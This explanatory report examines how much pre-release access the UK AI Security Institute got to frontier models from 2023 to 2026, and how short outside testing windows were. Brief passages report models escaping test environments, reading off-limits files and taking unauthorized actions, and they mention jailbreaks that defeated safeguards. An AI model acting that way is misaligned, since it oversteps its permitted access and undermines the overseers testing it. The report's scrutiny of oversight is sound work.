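Committee members asked how firm the agreement was. Clifford said the companies had agreed in the summit statement to provide access for pre-deployment testing, but the statement contains no such commitment. He acknowledged that the agreement was "non-binding" and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but said they were entering into it in good faith.

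The companies may have promised more in private. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models to the taskforce that became AISI. In November officials were still negotiating the contracts, which Clifford called "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The institute was asking for fairly limited access. It wanted to use each model in the form the public would get, without the model weights, on terms that prevented its questions from being used to train later models.

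Accounts differ even on which companies made the deal. The table includes the account in *Safety first?* (2024), a critical assessment of AISI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization.

| Date | Account | Companies | What they had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2023 | Bletchley chair's statement | Nine, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one | That collaborating with governments on tests was important |
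| November 8, 2023 | Clifford, to MPs | The same nine | To work with governments on tests before release |
| May 17, 2024 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic | To give AISI their latest models before release |
| May 20, 2024 | AISI | Several, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | To collaborate on safety evaluations |

No company seems to have written publicly that it would give AISI every new model before release. There was an understanding, which ministers described in public and the companies did not contradict. In an online debate about the dispute, some participants argued that this silence counts against the companies, which must have known that officials believed they had made a promise. Others replied that it is hard for a company to correct a prime minister during contract negotiations. Both points have some force. A company that withheld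 a model let down a government that was counting on it, but calling this a broken promise means treating the company's silence as agreement.

### Politico's report of April 2024

On April 17, 2024, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether AISI had access to the models developers were about to release. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park", according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), a parliamentary record republished by Parallel Parliament. She would not name the models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive".

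Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta had given AISI no access to models they were about to launch. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first.

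Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to the whole approach, telling Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. But few countries had a safety institute in April 2024, and the British and American ones had just agreed to work together, so companies did not face the burden they would if a dozen governments each wanted weeks to test a model. Meta also had a particular reason to accept early testing, since it publishes its models' weights and can't take them back if a tester later finds a danger.

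Jack Clark of Anthropic objected only on practical grounds. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," he told Politico, adding that Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. Clifford's account of the contracts supports Clark's point about the difficulty, although Google DeepMind had apparently managed it.

In an online discussion of the article soon afterwards, one commentator wrote that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it "very wrong". These people reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release, but that they could not say more because information about unreleased models is secret.

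This is second-hand and doesn't identify any model, but it is not implausible. Donelan's answer shows that the government was keeping such information private. In February the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had written that it had begun pre-deployment testing on "advanced AI systems", in the plural.

Later evidence mostly supports Politico's account. In its May progress report, the AI Security Institute mentioned just one frontier model that it had tested before deployment, along with "real engagement" from leading companies. It could have given a higher number without naming anyone, and it had good reason to, a month after an embarrassing article. Clark, speaking on the record, did not dispute that AISI had missed Claude 3. That September, OpenAI gave AISI early access to a version of its o1 model and described this as a first step in the partnership.

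The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Politico's finding about OpenAI and Meta concerned unreleased models, so either company could have granted access after the reporters' sources last checked. The case against Anthropic is the strongest because Claude 3 had been available since March.

In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on May 28, 2024, the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that the problem Politico had reported would undermine AISI's mission "if true". They asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before deployment, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. They also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* that it had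 asked the technology department whether AISI had tested all the models it had been promised, and had received no response.

### Agreements and joint tests in late 2024

Anthropic changed its practice first. In June 2024, two months after Clark's remark, it announced that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute.

OpenAI followed over the summer, when Altman promised the US institute early access to the company's next major model, according to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*. On August 29 the US institute announced formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In September OpenAI said it had formalized agreements with both the US and UK institutes. These agreements were a firmer basis for testing than anything the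 companies had accepted at Bletchley, although their full terms were still not public.

The two institutes then jointly tested two models before release. They published their results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, four weeks after Anthropic released it. They had tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and whether its safeguards held. Publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, worked in most cases. On December 18, 13 days after OpenAI released the full version of o1, the institutes reported that it had solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The best earlier model they compared it with had solved 35%.

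Joint tests partly answer Clegg's objection, because one exercise serves two governments. They also gave the public the names of the models and an account of what the testers found, which Donelan had refused to provide.

The August agreements solved only part of the problem. Meta, which had objected to early testing more broadly than Anthropic, was not a party to them. Users could already use the models by the time the test results were published. Early access also gave the institutes no power over a launch. Signing up more companies did not solve two problems that the Ada Lovelace Institute had raised in May: AISI could neither block a release nor impose conditions on one, and a company could pull a "bait-and-switch" by changing a model after AISI had tested it.

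By the end of 2024, though, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the particular failing that Politico reported. After the criticism, each gave AISI early access to a major new model, and the institutes confirmed this by publishing results.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2024, Google had the best reported record of giving AISI early access to its models. A year later, Google released its most capable model without first giving AISI access.

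The public did not learn this at the time. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* reports that in April 2025 Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about AISI's part in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI also found that Google did not identify the outside testers or say whether any government had taken part, either in the revised model card or in the technical reports it published up to June.

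On August 29 PauseAI published an open letter from 60 members of the UK parliament. The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. Fortune reported that they called Google's delay in publishing safety information "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI had tested the model. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable. For every release, they wanted it to name the government bodies and other outsiders who had tested the model and say when they had done so.

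Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the model's release on March 25. It named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google left out the date when it told Fortune that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement was accurate in that AISI had received the model, but many readers would have taken it to mean that AISI had tested the model before launch.

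Google called the March version experimental and did not release the finished model until June, so it can reasonably argue that AISI may have been able to test the model before release. But Google had quickly opened the March version to its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. A test that began after that could not have informed the decision to give them access.

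PauseAI based its accusation against Google on two of the Seoul commitments. In the first, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deployment and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". That phrase gives companies a lot of discretion, and PauseAI itself accused Google only of violating the commitment's spirit.

Under the Seoul text, PauseAI's complaint about Google's failure to explain is better founded than its complaint about late access. The eighth commitment is to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, so a company can comply without giving any government access, as long as it says so. Google could reply that this requires only a general description of its process, not a report on each model. But its silence is hard to reconcile with a promise of openness, because reporters had asked about this model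 and Google took more than four months to answer.

The late access was a lapse only if the Bletchley understanding was a promise. If so, it was also a recurrence, because the companies had made the promise as a group, and the group had already drawn public criticism in April 2024 for withholding models. It was not a recurrence for Google individually, because Politico had named Google DeepMind as the exception.

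The letter doesn't show that Google behaved worse than its competitors either. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. But by September the companies' reputations had largely reversed since the Politico story. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that campaigners worried about how Google DeepMind released models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

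### Gemini 3 and the "running commentary"

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, its launch announcement listed AISI among the bodies it had given early access. The announcement also named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors, names Google had left out of the safety report. Google had disclosed the same kind of information about Gemini 2.5 Pro only after five months and pressure from lawmakers.

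This meets the definition of a fix because Gemini 3 Pro was Google's next comparable flagship, although AISI lost early access to some new models in 2026. However, the evidence comes from Google, and it is unclear from the term "early access" how close the institute's version was to the released one, or whether Google waited for the test results.

A member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as the question assumed Google had done with Gemini 3. On January 14, 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or had access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neither confirmed nor corrected the assumption about Gemini 3.

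Donelan had given much the same answer 21 months earlier, under a different government. The secrecy is easy to justify before a launch, when even a model's existence can be a trade secret, but harder to justify afterwards. The MP had asked about models that were already public, and a yes or no for each would have revealed nothing about how they work or what the tests found.

The government may also be keeping quiet because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. If a minister named a company that had refused access, that company might be less willing to cooperate next time. But this silence also removes much of the pressure on companies to grant access. Google announced early access to Gemini 3, but a company that refuses access can simply not mention it.

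Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the government's total. Narayan told parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, both before and after deployment. He did not say how many it had tested before release. In May 2024 alone, AISI had published results for five models that were already public, so pre-release tests presumably account for well under the total. There is no official list of the models that AISI asked for and did not get.

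Without those figures, even a favorable verdict on the institute is hard to assess. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, credits AISI with building partnerships that secure access to leading companies' models. The joint tests of 2024 support that view, but they don't show whether AISI sees most major models before release or only those that companies choose to share.

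A legal duty to use outside testers would not necessarily fill the gap. The EU's Code of Practice requires independent evaluators, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that isn't exempt can hire a private firm instead of AISI. The British government could fill much of the gap itself if, some weeks after each major launch, it published the date AISI first received the model or stated that AISI had not received it before release.

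## Why did the UK institute lose early access again in 2026?

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, most likely because the White House wanted American officials to test new models before British officials did. Later that month Politico reported that the administration had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI. The administration reversed the request in October, and AISI very probably tested Anthropic's next Mythos model before its release in November.

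| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | AISI publishes its tests of Anthropic's Mythos preview |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June | US export restrictions cut off foreign users of both models |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; AISI has not received Mythos 5.1 |
| Early September | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
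| September 24 | Politico reports the White House request |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

### From testing models to choosing their users

In the spring, British and American testers both had access. AISI tested the Mythos preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, and it was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In May the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

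In June the administration began to influence who could use the models. It temporarily restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after Anthropic launched them, then lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding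 who gets access* (2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organizations had. British officials feared that other American developers would do the same. The Cabinet Office did not criticize Anthropic. It told ITPro that AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week".

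Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*.

It is unclear how many models AISI missed. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these launches as AISI's second setback within a month. But neither company confirmed withholding these models, and Stan's account names only Mythos 5.1 as a model AISI did not get.

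### Was Mythos 5.1 the first model withheld from AISI?

The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had withheld from AISI before launch. That conflicts with Google's account that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after release, unless the "experimental" version of March 2025 doesn't count as a launch.

ITPro made a narrower claim, that AISI had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. This doesn't fit the record either, because Anthropic reportedly released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving the institute time to test it. ITPro also wrote that AISI had access to Mythos 5 when it launched in April, but the April model was the preview. Anthropic announced Mythos 5 on June 9 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI later published findings about Mythos 5's behavior, so it did get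 access to the model, though not necessarily before the launch.

The case still differs from Google's, because Google had given AISI its model shortly after release and could say so when lawmakers complained. More than three weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it.

If the understanding reached at Bletchley counts as a promise, Anthropic's lapse recurred. The company drew criticism over Claude 3, gave AISI early access to its next major model, and then withheld a model two years later. Anthropic had an excuse in 2026 that it lacked in 2024, since its own government had apparently asked it not to share.

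### What AISI could not test

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1 from its launch on September 1, so AISI could have started testing that version then. But it would have learned little about hacking, the danger that most concerned both governments. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the two versions that Fable's performance on cyber tasks is therefore "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8.

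Without those filters, the model was much stronger. In an Anthropic test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. AISI had its own 32-step test and an April result for comparison, but it couldn't run the test on the new model.

Anthropic did use other outside testers. METR assessed whether the model could automate AI research, and three firms attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of it. These tests covered part of what AISI might have done, but Anthropic had reason to want more testers. It acknowledged in the card that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, had caught recent cases of its models getting out of test environments or reading files that should have been off limits.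 In August, according to The Next Web, AISI's testers also caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, American tests could not fully replace British ones, even judged on safety alone.

### The company's choice or the government's?

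Early coverage treated the decision as Anthropic's. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) said on September 9 that the company had "declined to submit" the model. Politico's later report made the White House look at least as responsible.

The administration's stated reason was that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There is some logic to this, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to whoever gets it first. But AISI wanted the model for testing, and British government networks need protection too. In October the UK announced that two pilot projects using advanced AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

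A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is compatible with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra if American officials finished with the model in time for the British to test it before launch. Under such a policy, AISI's testing time depends on how long the American review takes. An executive order in June called for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. If a company has a finished model 30 days before launch and American officials need 20 days, AISI can have the last ten, but if they need all 30, AISI gets no access before launch even though nobody has banned it from testing.

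Outsiders could not tell which of these applied. In August, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the administration was finalizing its review process but it was unclear whether it would ever publish the details.

It is somewhat uncertain how much the White House's request explains, because nobody seems to have reported its date, and it could have come after September 1. The best evidence that it came earlier, or that Anthropic was following similar instructions, is Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access to other partners, including international ones. Politico reported only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed" to the request.

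No report mentions a legal order behind the White House's request. Anthropic could have refused it, or postponed Mythos 5.1 until both governments had tested the model. Refusing would have been risky, because the same administration had cut off the company's foreign users in June. Postponing was safer politically, but it would have kept a useful tool from the American organizations that were defending their networks with it.

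Explaining the decision would have been much easier for Anthropic than refusing the request. It did not answer ITPro's questions and declined to comment to Politico. At Seoul it had promised to be open about how governments take part in assessing its models, so its silence is harder to excuse than its compliance. OpenAI also declined to comment on the request, but it isn't known to have withheld a model because of it.

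### The reversal and the models since

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would continue to test the most powerful models before release.

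Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). His caution was justified, because the reversal only removed an obstacle, and each company remained as free to withhold a model as it had been before September.

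Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change had expected the opposite. In September he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two more years "is unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

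The October reversal is evidence against the first part of that forecast, but not against its reasoning. Britain regained access by persuading the administration, which could change its mind again.

The Next Web wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, listed "UK AISI Testing" among the sections of the system card. The card for Mythos 5.1 had no such section. AISI very probably had the model before launch, since its results were in the card so soon. By The Next Web's test, Anthropic fixed the lapse at its next comparable release, about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

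It is unclear whether OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, or whether Google did so for Gemini 4. Gemini 4 Argon would be the more revealing case, because Google gave it to its first outside users on September 30, while the White House request was still in force. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, but a policy covering "every new frontier model" would have applied to Google as well. The British government is unlikely to settle the question, because it refuses to say which models AISI receives.

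### The British law that never arrived

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the withholding by arguing that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth".

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the British government would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they expected it to require developers to hand over large models for testing by AISI. They postponed it again that summer in favor of a broader bill. When Washington made its request in 2026, AISI's access still depended on the companies' consent.

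Even a testing law might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations. Fable 5.1, a version of the same model, was on general release, so a law could have given AISI access to the model that way, but only if it entitled AISI to test the model with its safeguards removed. If the law covered only the product on sale, AISI would have received a version that redirects most questions about hacking to Opus 4.8.

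Even under a well-written law, Anthropic would have faced a conflict between a British legal duty and an American request. It could have cited the duty to refuse the White House, or kept Fable 5.1 out of Britain until American officials had finished. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that, after the reversal, ministers were preparing to call for international regulation. International rules could spare companies that conflict, provided the United States agreed to them.

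## How much time do outside testers get before a release?

Outside testers may get very little time with a model before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra before its release that September. The White House and Seoul commitments call for testing before release but set no minimum length. The EU's Code of Practice has a guideline of at least 20 business days, which none of the best-documented testing periods clearly meets. Testing times have not shrunk steadily, though, and many go unreported.

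### GPT-4o's single week

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to launch the model in May. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said "We basically failed at the process."

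A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version was released, but apparently not the release date. Because of the rush, the team also warned the advisory group that reviews the results to expect limited time for its analysis.

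OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in the future.

These were OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders seem to have had much longer. In the GPT-4o system card, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI wrote that red-teamers had access to successive snapshots of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. They were not testing the final version for all that time. A single figure for how long a company tested a model can mislead, because the same launch can involve a rushed week for one group of testers and a couple of months for another.

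### From months to "just days"

On April 11, 2025, nine months after the Post's article and five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI allowed less than a week for some tests, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

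The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. A developer can fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialized data, to find out how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, instead of the finished model.

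OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning.

The point about automation is reasonable for a fixed set of questions that software can put to a model overnight. It is less persuasive for outside testers, who may not have systems like OpenAI's and have to adapt their own tools to a model they have never seen.

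The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect, because its six months of testing covered the whole effort, while "days" describes how long particular people had to test particular models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not state how long any of them had access. The six months show that OpenAI once took much longer over a release, but they are a poor baseline for how much time a single outside group should expect.

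### Documented testing windows

Developers don't report in any standard way how long outside testers get, and the figures are scattered across system cards and reports from METR, which measures how well models can work on their own. miclchen's compilation gathers many of these figures, with quotations from the originals. miclchen used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to do the research, then spot-checked and corrected the result, so the rows below that rely on the compilation are less certain than the others.

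The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI gave the dates for GPT-5.5 in its system card. Neither METR (2026) nor Anthropic gave the length of the tests listed for two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Business days are the weekdays from the first day to the last, or five per week where the dates aren't known. The last percentage column compares them with the EU's 20 business days.

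| Model and release | Tester | Reported window | Business days | Share of 20 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10–15 | 50–75% | miclchen |
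| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Under a week | 5 at most | 25% at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | 30% | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
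| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 15% | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | 30% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not reported | – | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | AISI | Not reported | – | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | 3 at most | 15% at most | OpenAI |

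OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it took three weeks. Both figures may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had only 10 or 11 working days. Either way, METR had longer than the "just days" the Financial Times reported, so the experience of the newspaper's eight sources was not universal.

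Charnock and colleagues write that outside testers had "less than a week" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one place and one week in another. The dates suggest that the difference is small, since AISI got an early snapshot on Monday, September 22, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday.

Outside testers may also have less time than the gap between first access and release suggests. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that its testing window was shorter than those dates imply.

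### The 20-day guideline

Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same number but says only that it is "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". A short test of a minor update could therefore be defensible, but Astra doesn't fit that exception, since OpenAI described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

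Of all the testers, METR came closest to getting the recommended time, with GPT-5. Its evaluation took three weeks, or 75% of the guideline. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. If METR kept its access until the release, it had exactly 20 business days before launch day. OpenAI met the guideline only if it counts the time a tester has access, rather than the time spent testing.

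AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the 20 in the guideline. Anthropic could have given it the other 17 by sharing the model in early January or by postponing the launch from February 5 to early March. Such a delay would hurt a company with competitors, and it would recur at every major release. Google released two of its small Gemini models three weeks apart in 2026, so a full test of the second would have had to begin before the first was released.

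Charnock and colleagues name two other drawbacks of longer windows. Developers have to assign staff to oversee the testing, and a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version tested is too different from the one released. Critics commonly want testers to have more time and to test the final model, but the second drawback makes it harder to do both.

Even with a short testing window, the model tested may differ from the one released. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Both differed slightly from the version OpenAI deployed, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on that version. A developer could reduce the problem by sharing an early checkpoint for most of the four weeks and the near-final model for the last few days. Testers could then build and debug their tests on the first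 version and rerun them on the second.

Charnock and colleagues consider these drawbacks manageable. They class one to three weeks as a short testing period, in which testers often find only obvious weaknesses. By that measure, even METR's test of GPT-5 was short.

Missing the guideline does not necessarily break a rule. The first four models in the table came out before the Code took effect, and only Astra came out after the European Commission gained the power to enforce it. The word "most" also allows exceptions. Apollo was one of several outside testers, and AISI also tested Astra before its release, so OpenAI could argue that the testing as a whole was long enough. It would need to disclose the other testers' dates to make that case convincing.

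The launch schedule doesn't fully explain why Apollo had only three days, either. In early August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The model came out nearly four weeks later, so the delay alone was about as long as the guideline calls for. OpenAI may have had good reason to keep outsiders away from the model while it tightened security, and the near-final version that Apollo tested may not have existed until late in that period.

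### Have the windows steadily shrunk?

METR's tests of OpenAI models, the longest run of comparable figures, don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had about five business days each for o1-preview in 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had at least ten for o3 and 15 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after the Financial Times reported that testing time had fallen sharply. METR then had ten for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that model was specialized for programming and may have needed less testing.

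METR's list of evaluations, on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has no model report between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reported that it could use the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and read the model's raw reasoning, but its report doesn't include the dates or length of its access.

AISI had at most five business days to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, six for Claude Opus 4.5 and three for Claude Opus 4.6. Three figures from less than five months are too few to establish a trend.

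METR had 15 business days with GPT-5, and Apollo had three with Astra a year later. METR mainly measured what GPT-5 could do, while Apollo tested whether Astra would deceive people or sabotage their work. The two groups may have asked for different amounts of time, so the 80% difference may overstate the decline. A fair comparison would need Apollo's testing time for GPT-5 or METR's for Astra.

The best evidence that testing windows have shortened is that none of the documented ones from 2026 is longer than six business days, while three from 2025 were ten or more. This deserves some weight, although only four windows from 2026 are documented and none of them is for METR, which had the long ones in 2025. The longest 2026 window, SecureBio's, is slightly longer than METR's for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Testing time has clearly varied a lot and may have shortened since the middle of 2025, but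 the available figures can't show a steady fall from months to days.

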